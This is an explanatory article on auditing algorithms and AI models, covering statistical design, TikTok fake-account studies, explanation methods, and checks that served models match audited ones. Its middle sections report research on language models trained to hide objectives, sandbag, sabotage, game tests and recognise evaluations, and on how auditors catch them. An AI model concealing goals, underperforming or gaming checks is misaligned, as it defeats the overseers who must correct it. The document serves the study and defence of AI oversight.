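Because the formula squares the gap, detecting a gap half the size takes roughly four times as many people. Readers of an audit that found "no significant difference" among a few hundred applicants should check how large a difference it could have missed.

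Matching greatly reduces the number of candidates an audit needs. If Gao and colleagues had sent GPT-4o-mini 24,024 White-named candidates and 24,024 unrelated Black-named ones, the margin of error would have been about 0.9 points, too wide to detect the 0.61-point gap. With matched pairs, the margin was about 0.26 points.

A large number of tests can also give a false impression of certainty. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests, but based them on only 12 applications each for hiring, lending and medical triage. If the 12 job applications are unusual, sending them thousands of times won't make the results more representative. Gao and colleagues used four pairs for each advertisement, and accounted for the similarity between those pairs by calculating intervals from whole advertisements instead of single pairs.

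### Many subgroups, many false alarms

If an auditor follows the example of Gender Shades and tests every combination of race, gender and age, each test can produce a false alarm. Suppose the auditor runs 20 independent tests and counts as evidence of bias any result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. Even if the system treats everyone equally, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

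The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 14 models, Gao and colleagues needed a probability below 0.36% to count a racial gap as significant. Gemini-2.5-flash, at 4.1%, and Grok-4.1-fast, at 1.9%, no longer qualified. But a stricter threshold requires more data. With 20 tests, an auditor needs about 550 people per group instead of 290 to detect the 10-point gap, and each subgroup has fewer people than the whole sample.

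A milder correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the results the auditor reports. Vohra and Ravikiran applied it to 36 comparisons planned in advance, and none remained significant. To check whether their test could detect bias, they planted artificial biases of known size. They reliably recovered the larger ones but not those as small as the effects in dispute. In hiring, extra data let them rule out a ranking penalty as large as one an earlier study had reported for a different kind of decision. They could not rule it out for lending or triage.

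Bandy warns that an auditor can nearly always find some measure that suggests unfairness, and a company can nearly always find one that suggests the opposite. An auditor can guard against this by writing down the main subgroups and the measure before collecting data. They can still look at other subgroups, but should check any surprising result on new data before publishing it as a finding.

### Fake accounts on TikTok

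To study a video feed that depends on what a person has watched before, researchers create accounts and give them a viewing history instead of using matched CVs. For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues started 21 accounts a week from April to November 2024 and made them appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. On most of the accounts, they spent a day playing up to 400 videos that favoured one party, then six days playing whatever TikTok recommended. Three AI models classified the videos' politics from their transcripts.

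TikTok accounts with a Republican history received about 11.8% more videos that matched their party than accounts with a Democratic history did. The Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more videos from the other side than the Republican accounts did. Since the accounts followed the same routine, their viewing history is the likely cause of the difference. The reason TikTok's software responded this way is less clear. The imbalance remained after the researchers allowed for likes, views and followers, but this doesn't show that anyone at TikTok intended it.

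Only 323 of the 567 runs were usable, because TikTok shut down some accounts and internet failures interrupted other runs. If TikTok had shut down more accounts of one party, the remaining accounts would have been a skewed sample, so the researchers compared accounts in pairs from the same state and week. They had planned to continue past the inauguration in January 2025 but had to stop after TikTok improved its detection of automated accounts in November.

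Auditors who use fake accounts also need to check that the recommendation software has detected the preferences each account is meant to show. For *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers trained 25 accounts on partisan channels, then looked at about 60 recommended videos for each to confirm that TikTok had detected the account's leaning. Without this check, an auditor who finds no difference can't tell whether the platform treats both sides alike or failed to detect the accounts' leanings.

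### What real users can contribute

People can donate their data by installing a browser extension, saving their screens or requesting their records from a platform, as European law allows. These data show how people actually use a service, which is difficult to imitate with a program. They also contain details that only the user can check. In one study that Bandy reviewed, 183 people looked at what data companies had recorded about them and judged 40% of the entries "not at all accurate". Some unemployed people were listed as corporate executives.

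Donated data can't easily show why users got different results, because nobody assigned them to groups. If women on a jobs site see lower-paid vacancies than men, the software may be treating them differently, or the women may have searched for different jobs. The volunteers may also be unlike other users, and people are reluctant to share data about health or money, where the harm could be greatest. Surveys avoid some of the technical work but rely on memory, which Sandvig and colleagues consider a serious source of error.

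Some researchers think hiring testers is the most promising audit design. An auditor could pay people in many places to run the same searches and send in the results, which would show the effect of location without any deception. This costs more than using a program to run the searches, and each tester's search history may still affect the results.

Auditors can use one design to check another. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, repeated earlier fake-account studies and then used European data law to request TikTok's records on their own accounts. They found that the platform might have ignored some of the accounts' likes and follows. An auditor who saw only the recommendations would have concluded that liking a video has little effect, even though TikTok may not have counted the likes.

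### Unknown groups, changing systems and random answers

An auditor who writes the CVs decides which trait each one signals. With scraped profiles or donated data, the auditor often has to guess people's race or gender from names and photographs, and wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose two groups of equal size have true selection rates of 30% and 20%, and the auditor misclassifies 15% of each group as the other. The measured rates become 28.5% and 21.5%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7. Broad categories can also hide differences. In Urman and colleagues' review, 32 of the 38 audits that covered gender used only two categories, as did five of the 17 that covered race.

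Systems also change while the auditor is working. If an auditor tests men's CVs one week and women's the next, an update in between can look like discrimination. It is safer to send both sets of CVs at nearly the same time, in random order, and to record the date and model version. Even a sound result may become outdated. An earlier TikTok study found that following an account influenced recommendations most, but when Mosnar and colleagues ran their tests in early 2025, more than three years later, watch time mattered most. Their work took about nine person-months, partly because TikTok's website had changed too much for the old programs to run.

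Language models can give different answers to the same question. Auditors usually set the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero. Gao and colleagues treat the answers at that setting as fixed, but Vohra and Ravikiran point out that some variation can remain. In a matched test, random changes favour each side of the pairs about equally often, so they tend to make a gap between groups harder to detect without creating one. An auditor can measure this variation by sending some CVs twice without changing them.

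An audit of a personalised service needs to measure how much the results differ between accounts that behave identically. Mosnar and colleagues ran two such accounts at the same time and counted how many of the recommended videos differed. Auditors can attribute a difference to the behaviour under study only if it is larger than the difference between identical accounts.

### Terms of service and safe harbours

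Many platforms' terms of service forbid automated queries and fake accounts. In the United States, researchers also feared the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime. In 2014, one of Sandvig's co-authors received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal under the Act. The group favoured hired testers partly because a person using a website in the normal way was much less likely to break the law than a program doing the same thing.

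The criminal risk has fallen since then. In 2020, in a case brought by Sandvig and other researchers, a federal judge ruled that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Act. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. But a company can still close an auditor's account or sue for breach of contract, and the law differs in other countries. If only the developer offers access to a language model, losing an account can end the audit.

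Breaking a platform's terms of service may be wrong in some cases even if it is legal. In 2001 a business professor at Columbia University sent New York restaurants false letters complaining of food poisoning to see how they would respond, and about two dozen owners sued. Sandvig and colleagues argue that only an important question can justify deceiving people in this way. Fake job applications take up recruiters' time, and enough fake accounts could change what a platform recommends to real users.

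A safe harbour would protect researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Under a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue them, or a law prevents it from doing so. Under a technical safe harbour, the company also agrees not to suspend their accounts. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports broad support for both at a workshop that October. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said there that existing legal protections cover tests of software security but need to be extended to tests for bias, discrimination and harmful outputs. Researchers who test a model for bias against women may therefore have less protection than those who test its security.

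The main objection to safe harbours is that they weaken liability. A careless tester might extract personal information from a model and leave it where others can find it. The people affected never agreed to take part, and if the safe harbour blocked every claim, they would have no remedy. A thief could also escape liability by pretending to be a researcher. This is a good argument against a blanket exemption, but a narrower rule could protect researchers from claims about access, such as a breach of the terms of service, and leave them liable for any damage they cause. It could also require them to collect no more personal data than they need and to stop once they have shown the fault.

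The objection is stronger when "safe harbour" means protecting a company from lawsuits because its system has passed an audit. A rejected applicant could then lose a valid claim because an auditor chosen and paid by the company had approved the tool. Protecting outside researchers would tend to help that applicant, who otherwise has little chance of finding out how the system treats other people.

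## Looking inside opaque models

An auditor who tests a system from the outside has to think of the right inputs to send. White-box access does not by itself remove this limit, because although a model's weights determine how it responds to every possible input, nobody can read them.

Source code contains names and comments, so an auditor can search it for "gender" and see what the program does there. A neural network's weights have no such labels. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, has 70 billion weights, too many for a person to read. Reading them individually would also reveal almost nothing, because what each one does depends on the others. Training adjusts the weights together, so each behavior is usually spread across many weights, and each weight contributes to many unrelated behaviors. Activations, the values the network computes as it processes an input, are just as hard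 to interpret. *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the home page of Anthropic's research on this problem, says of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

Auditors therefore rely on tools that turn these numbers into something a person can understand, and then have to judge whether the result accurately describes the model.

### Scoring each input's influence

For decision systems, the usual tools explain one decision at a time by giving each input a score for its influence. One popular method, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a hiring tool gives the average applicant 50 points and gives one applicant 80, using her typing test and her years of experience:

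| What the tool knows about her | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 |
| Typing test only | 60 |
| Experience only | 50 |
| Both | 80 |

If the test comes first, it adds 10 points and experience then adds 20. If experience comes first, it adds nothing and the test then adds 30. SHAP averages over the possible orders, which gives the test 20 points and experience 10. The scores always add up to the decision:

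score = average score + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here each φ is the influence of one input, so 80 = 50 + 20 + 10. Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record, runs them through the tool, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Both methods work with black-box access if the tool returns scores. With access to the tool's weights, an auditor can also calculate influence from gradients.

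An auditor can use these scores to notice, for instance, that a model gives more weight to a postcode than to a qualification. But auditors can easily read too much into them. If a model never receives an applicant's race, the influence score for race is zero, even if postcode closely tracks race. For the hospital software that predicted cost in place of illness, influence scores would presumably have shown, accurately, that past medical claims strongly influenced the predictions, but not whether cost was the right thing to predict.

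A dishonest company can also build a model that fools SHAP and LIME. Both methods feed the model artificial records, many of which look unlike any real person. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that judged real defendants by race alone but switched to a harmless input when a record looked artificial, so the explanations mostly named the harmless input as the main influence. Some explanation methods for image models fail even without deliberate deception. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that several of them highlighted much the same parts of a picture after the researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers.

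### Explanations checked against a known rule

It is hard to tell whether an explanation is right when nobody knows the true reason for a decision. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training 720 small language models to follow rules they had chosen for decisions such as whether to buy a car, given ten facts about it. Each rule used between one and four of the ten facts. They trained some models to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give a false explanation based on other facts, and some to give no explanation.

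An AI system then saw ten decisions by each model, worked out a rule and used it to predict the model's other decisions. These are the shares it predicted correctly:

| What the model learned to give as its reason | Ten decisions only | Plus the model's own explanation | Plus the best influence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| The true rule | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
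| A false rule | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

When the model's explanations of its decisions were accurate, they worked about as well as any internal tool. When they were inaccurate, gradient-based influence scores helped by four or five points, and the other internal tools did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues found that many of those tools mostly detected which facts were in the question, whether or not the model used them in its decision.

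With harder rules that used four facts, the best scores made it much easier to identify the right facts, but predictions were still only about 61% correct, not far above a coin toss. Someone can know that a car's price matters without knowing the price at which the answer changes. These were small models with simple rules, so explanations of a real lending or hiring model could well be less complete.

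### Rudin's case for models that people can read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* that high-stakes decisions should not depend on such explanations. She points out that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model, making the original unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong about one person in ten, and nobody can tell which people those are.

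Her second argument is that opaque models are often no more accurate. When the inputs are a table of meaningful facts, a carefully built simple model can usually match a complicated one. Her example uses the Florida data that ProPublica collected for its study of COMPAS. A program found a short list of rules that predicts a new arrest within two years if the person is:

- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
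- anyone with more than three previous offences

The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which can use more than 100 pieces of information. Anyone can see that the list treats young men more harshly and can object to that in court.

Rudin also uses COMPAS to show how an explanation can mislead. ProPublica had fitted its own simple formula to the scores and concluded that race affected them after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replied that COMPAS probably uses age in a more complicated way than ProPublica's formula did, which could make race seem to matter when it doesn't. Her objection doesn't affect ProPublica's comparison of error rates, which depended only on scores and outcomes.

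Among the critics, Zachary Lipton has argued that simple types of model are not always readable, because nobody can follow a formula with thousands of terms. Readable models can also give people false confidence. In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, people estimated flat prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were better at predicting what it would do but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Companies add that a published formula is easy to copy and easy for applicants to game.

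For most hiring, lending and court tools, Rudin's argument for readable models is stronger. A company that claims to need an opaque model for such a tool can show how much accuracy it would lose with a readable one, and an auditor can check the comparison. A readable model can still have a bad target, as a one-line formula for medical cost would. For chatbots, no readable model performs nearly as well as a large neural network, so auditors have to work with opaque models.

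### Planting a secret and looking for it

A language model may have behaviours that nobody intended, and an auditor who finds none can't tell whether the model has none or the audit missed them. Researchers deal with this by holding auditing games, in which one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model and auditors who don't know what it is try to discover it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that scores answers. The researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a language model on documents describing these flaws. Further training taught it to exploit many of them and to hide this. It also exploited flaws that had appeared only in the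 documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model.

Four teams had three days to find the objective. Three of them had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded, using unusual prompts, searches of the training data and tools for reading activations. The fourth could only send inputs and read outputs, and it failed. Since that team lacked both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which of the two it needed.

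People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that replayed it many times. A single agent found the objective in only 13% of attempts, because it tended to fix on an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Both the internal tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. The developers had used this game to improve the agents, so the rates may overstate their ability.

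### AuditBench

Studying one planted objective provides little evidence about others. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is flattering every user, for example, and another is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in some models with invented documents describing it and in others with conversations demonstrating it. They then used a milder or stricter form of training to stop each model revealing its behaviour when asked.

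The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under audit, and in most runs it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right:

| Tool in addition to chat | Needs internal access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second AI model | No | 58.0% |
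| Imitating the user, with prompts from a second AI model | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of the answer, with prompts from a second AI model | No | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the second AI model | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In text completion, the auditor drops the chat format and has the model continue fragments of ordinary text. Training that stops a chatbot from revealing something in conversation may not work in this setting. The auditor doesn't need the model's weights, but does need a way to send text without the chat format. Many commercial services don't offer this, so the auditor may have to ask for it.

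Text completion succeeded in 58.0% of runs on average, but the rate varied widely between models. It was more than 80% on models trained with documents and, inferring from the overall average, only about 31% on those trained with conversations.

Internal tools also helped on some models but not others. They included steering, which adds numbers to the activations to push the model's answers in a chosen direction, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into "features" that researchers can label with a topic. On document-trained models with the milder concealment training, the five internal tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On conversation-trained models with the same concealment training, they made almost no difference. After the stricter training, the agent's success rate was three to four percentage points lower with these tools than with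 chat alone.

### Good evidence, wrong conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues found several reasons why more information can make an auditor worse. Agents often neglected a useful tool. When they had to write their own text fragments, they did not use text completion at all in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Noisy tools also produced false leads. For example, models steered towards honesty often generated confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agents spent their time investigating these.

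The hardest problem was turning a clue into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. This is a strong clue for anyone who already knows about the cheating, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. A tool can therefore get a good rating from a judge who knows the answer and still be of little use in an audit.

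A sparse autoencoder sometimes gave the agent enough of a clue to find a model's behaviour. One model criticised AI regulation when users brought up specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, because features about government and regulation led it to ask about AI policy.

### Why the two results differ

The winning teams in Marks and colleagues' study had access to the model's internals, while AuditBench's best tool needed none. These results conflict less than they seem to. The winning teams also had the training data, which AuditBench's agent never saw. They were skilled researchers with three days to follow up weak clues, whereas the agent was a small model with a limit on how much it could write. Marks and colleagues had also planted their objective partly with documents, the method that made AuditBench's models easiest to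 audit with internal tools.

Internal tools are probably good for finding where to look, and their value probably depends on the auditor using them. No experiment has yet varied the auditor, the training data and the internal tools separately on the same set of models, so we don't know how much each contributes.

AuditBench also doesn't measure how often the agent wrongly flags a harmless model, which matters in real audits, because all 56 of its models had hidden behaviors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the UK AI Security Institute and its partners mixed harmless models with models that hide their abilities. The auditors could not reliably tell the two kinds apart. Detectors that read activations showed some promise, but they also raised false alarms over harmless oddities such as overusing double negatives.

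### Planted behaviour and the real thing

All these games depend on the doubtful assumption that a planted behaviour resembles one that arises by accident in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a behaviour through a short burst of extra training on one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) showed that comparing a model's activations before and after this training can reveal the subject, even when the model is processing unrelated text.

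In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the method of planting a quirk in a model affects how easily it can be found. They gave small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One tool, an AI model trained to describe activations in words, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models that had learned it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by copying another model's answers. Mixing the quirk into a normal stage of training, which is closer to how an accidental habit would arise, also tended to make it harder to find.

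The strongest results needed the original model for comparison. No version of a frontier model is known to be free of faults, but an auditor could ask the developer for copies saved earlier in training.

Real faults are not necessarily harder to find than planted ones. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted medical biases, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients, and checked how much of the original model's ability survived. Models biased by race gave clearer internal evidence of the bias when they kept more medical accuracy, but the evidence was less clear in models biased by gender that kept more conversational ability. These are correlations, but they mean that auditors cannot estimate their success rate on real faults by applying a standard discount to their rate on planted ones.

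### Audits of real models in 2026

Developers now use these methods before they release models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing as one of three approaches, alongside fixed tests and monitoring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on the company's alignment assessment to argue that its models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive faults that nobody has noticed, so the strength of that argument depends on how well the assessment can find such faults.

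*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test of auditing at Anthropic. The team trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless ones. An AI agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the models, and a researcher with two hours to review the results classified all five models correctly. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because clear evidence in single conversations got lost among thousands of others. The test was easy because the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their sabotage, and the researcher passed it by reading conversations, without tools for examining the models' internals.

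Tools for examining a model's internals contributed to the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of AI models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. During the audit, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so, and the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

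Those checks are essential because a description can help rebuild an activation and still be false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on a smaller model in which researchers started training from implausible descriptions. The resulting tool rebuilt activations almost as accurately as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. An auditor should therefore treat fluent sentences about what a model is "thinking" as leads to investigate.

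Demand for such leads is growing. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks to immediate safety work, including investigations of real incidents. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves auditors less to read.

These audits of real models were first-party, and much of the research on the tools also comes from Anthropic or people connected with it. To repeat the work on Claude Opus 4.6, an outside auditor would need access to the model's activations, Anthropic's tools or the means to build similar ones, and enough time to test each lead with another method.

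## Checking that test answers match real use

An audit describes how a system answered the auditor, but the system may answer the public differently. The company may have updated the system in good faith since the audit, or it may have given the auditor false answers. A language model may also change its answers in response to signs of a test, which can mislead an auditor even when the company is honest.

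### One name, many configurations

A model's name does not refer to a fixed set of files, as a software version number normally does. The name GPT-4o covers the weights, hidden instructions, safety filters and the software that runs them, and OpenAI can change any of these without changing the name. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. Researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not know whether their results still applied.

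Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, measured how much the configuration behind a single model name varies. OpenAI attached a code to each response to identify the configuration that produced it. Between March and May 2026, the researchers sent the same prompt with the same settings about 11,600 times to each of six model names. They received between 37 and 223 different codes per name, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's responses. This was also true of names that include a date, which auditors tend to treat as fixed versions.

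A new code doesn't prove that the answers changed. OpenAI does not document exactly what the code covers, and a change of hardware alone might produce a new one. But an auditor still can't use these codes to confirm that the system in service is the one they audited. OpenAI has also marked the code as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface. Auditors who want to check this later should therefore save a large sample of the system's answers during the audit.

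### Does the service run the model it advertises?

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and many companies sell access to the models. A company can cut its costs by storing the weights less precisely, and its customers would see only slightly different text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for such changes.

In the main version, they took 25 unfinished paragraphs from Wikipedia and collected about ten continuations of each from the company's service, and as many from a copy of the published model. They then compared continuations of the same paragraph two at a time, counting the positions where both had the same character:

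D = S(reference, reference) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(reference, service)

Here S is the average similarity between two continuations from the sources in brackets. If the service runs the published model, its continuations should be as similar to the reference's continuations as those are to one another, so D should be close to zero. To see how far D can be from zero by chance, the researchers also calculated it for pairs of samples both taken from the reference.

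In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 services from nine companies, for less than a dollar per test, and found that 11 produced text that differed from the output of Meta's original weights. Perplexity's services failed every test. Its version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. A difference is not necessarily a fault. Services whose text differed more also tended to differ more in their scores on a programming test, but the two were only moderately related. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose services all passed. The paper discloses this conflict of interest.

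A company could also run the advertised model for most requests and a cheaper one for the rest. This is harder to detect because honest companies choose different settings, such as how random the answers are, and each choice changes the text a little. A test that allows for these differences may miss a small fraud. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, examined services that replaced the model in 10% of requests. An adapted version of the earlier test, using 200 short requests and allowing for honest variation, never detected the substitution.

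TokenRhythm's own test scores how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. A change of settings makes the whole batch more or less surprising, while a substitute model adds a few very surprising answers. The test corrects for the overall shift and then counts the extreme answers. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and settings. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, it never detected the substitution. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 services that ran the advertised model.

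TokenRhythm's test requires the weights of the advertised model, so outsiders can't use it on GPT or Claude. For those models, an auditor can use the method of Gao, Liang and Guestrin to compare the model's current answers with those saved during the audit. Both tests look for patterns across many answers and can't show whether a particular answer is genuine. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts them with checks that use a shared random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. With the seed and the weights, an auditor can rerun a request and compare the two answers.

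*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns that passing the test does not prove that a company serves the model faithfully, because the test covers only the samples compared. A company that recognised the test prompts could also run the right model only for those. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore recommend that testers blend in with normal users by varying their accounts, locations and patterns of use.

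### Meta and the Japanese regulators

The risk that a company will recognise an investigator's queries is real. In December 2025, Reuters drew on Meta's internal documents to describe how the company had prepared for such queries (republished in Carrier Management, 2025).

In 2024, scam ads were flooding Facebook and Instagram in Japan, and Meta feared that the government would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff realised that regulators were judging the problem by searching Meta's ad library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. They identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scams in the library, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months, they were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, with none on the last four days of that week. A prominent legislator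 said fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the requirement.

Meta later drew up keyword lists for other countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". It also changed the library so that searches showed only active ads by default, which removed past scams from the results.

Regulators treated their searches of Meta's ad library as a sample of all the ads. Meta's documents describe the aim of removing scam ads from the library as making problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the removals were not misleading because the company also removed the ads from its platforms. The deletions presumably protected some people, and none of the search results was false, but Meta had removed scam ads more thoroughly from the regulators' sample than from the rest.

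Regulators could have discovered this by measuring scams in a second way that Meta could not anticipate, such as by asking a random group of users to send in the ads they saw. If scams had fallen much faster in the searches than in users' feeds, the regulators would have had reason to distrust the searches. They could also have asked Meta for its internal estimates. The company had calculated that about 18% of its advertising in Taiwan broke at least one of its rules against false advertising or the sale of banned products.

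### Check queries

Companies can falsify answers by giving an auditor different decisions from the ones ordinary users get. Regulators often have to announce an audit in advance, which makes their queries easy to recognise. A company may need to change only a few decisions to make its system look fairer. If an auditor sends a hiring tool 400 applications, 200 from each of two groups, two false answers for one group can reduce the measured demographic parity gap, the difference between the groups' selection rates, by one percentage point.

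An auditor can look for this with check queries, whose true answers they already know. "True" here means the answer ordinary users get, whether or not it is the right decision. For example, the auditor could apply through the public website under an ordinary name, note the result, and later include the same application in the official audit. The company gives itself away if it alters the answer to any check query. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the probability of catching it:

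P(detection) = 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

- n is the number of queries in the audit.
- m is the number of answers the company altered.
- k is the number of check queries.
- q is the probability that the company fails to recognise a check query as one.

The share of altered answers is m/n, so each check query has a probability of qm/n of exposing the company. The company escapes only if all k of them fail to. For the audit of 400 applications, the formula gives:

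| Altered answers | Gap they can hide | 20 check queries, q = 1 | 20 check queries, q = 0.5 | 100 check queries, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 point | 10% | 5% | 39% |
| 10 | 5 points | 40% | 22% | 92% |
| 40 | 20 points | 88% | 64% | over 99% |

Check queries therefore expose large deceptions well but often miss small ones. This matters most when a system is just over the limit, because the company then needs only a small deception to pass. Auditors can add more check queries, but each one takes work to prepare, and sending too many through the public service may attract attention.

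A mismatch between a system's test answers and its answers in real use is evidence of falsification only if the system would otherwise have given the same answer both times. Auditors therefore need the same precautions against updates and random variation as in any other external test.

When the auditor cannot obtain the company's ordinary answers, data with known correct answers can help. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) studied an auditor who holds a private set of such data, such as posts that a moderation system should clearly allow. A company that changes decisions only to even out results between two groups will usually get some of them wrong. The auditor therefore suspects falsification if the answers look fair but contain more errors than a competent system should make.

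Setting the error limit is difficult because an honest company with a mediocre model could exceed it. The data also have to stay secret, because Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company that knows exactly what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. A public dataset therefore gives the auditor much less protection.

### Hiding the audit in a larger set

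Another defence is to stop the company from knowing which answers count. Godinot and colleagues, who cite Meta's ad library as a motivating example, propose the following procedure:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of cases.
2. The company records its answer to every case and commits to the answers cryptographically, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor picks some of the cases at random and looks up those answers by private information retrieval, a technique for reading an entry in a database without revealing which entry it is.
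4. The auditor calculates the gap from those answers alone.

A company that wants to cheat now has to alter answers across the whole set. It also has to remove more of the gap than before, because the auditor's random sample could by chance show a larger gap than the full set.

Godinot and colleagues calculated how hiding an audit among more people affects detection on several datasets. They assumed a company that wanted to hide half of the gap between groups and would recognise one check query in five. On the COMPAS data on Florida defendants, their model had a gap of 16.4 points between racial groups. In an ordinary audit of 1,389 people, the company would need to alter 39 answers, and 20 check queries would expose it 36.5% of the time. With the same audit hidden among 2,778 people, it would need to alter 156 answers, and the detection rate would rise to 60.1%. The company alters four times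 as many answers, but detection rises by less than that because the changes are spread over twice as many people.

The method did little for a set of social media posts in which the smaller language group made up only 8% of the data and the gap was 0.8 points. With 50 check queries, the detection rate rose from 1.5% to 2.8%. The figures for hidden audits also assume a cautious company that alters 156 answers, enough to erase the COMPAS gap completely. A company willing to risk failing the audit could alter fewer and be harder to catch.

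The extra work is modest, although the company has to process more cases. Looking up an answer takes about a millisecond in a small database and less than four seconds in an eight-gigabyte one. The main weakness is that the company still knows the large set, so it could prepare fairer answers for every case in it and go on treating real applicants as before. Only the check queries could then expose the company. The auditor also learns little about real applicants if the set doesn't resemble them.

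Several organisations can make an audit harder to recognise by each sending queries from its own records and pooling the totals, but one of them may secretly work for the company. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) found that in a simulation with 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones could make an unfair model look fair by reporting invented totals. They propose collecting the figures in rounds and giving less weight to any auditor whose new figures don't fit its own earlier ones. They don't compare auditors with one another, because an honest hospital with unusual patients would then look suspicious. With this defence, models with a moderate or large fairness gap never passed the audit, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, although the simulation assumed that the dishonest auditors did not coordinate.

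### What no limited audit can guarantee

Even if every answer in an audit is genuine, the company can replace the system the next day. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how unfair the replacement could be if it had to give the same answers as before in every case the auditor had checked. In the worst case, the demographic parity gap can grow by at least:

(N − B) / s_max

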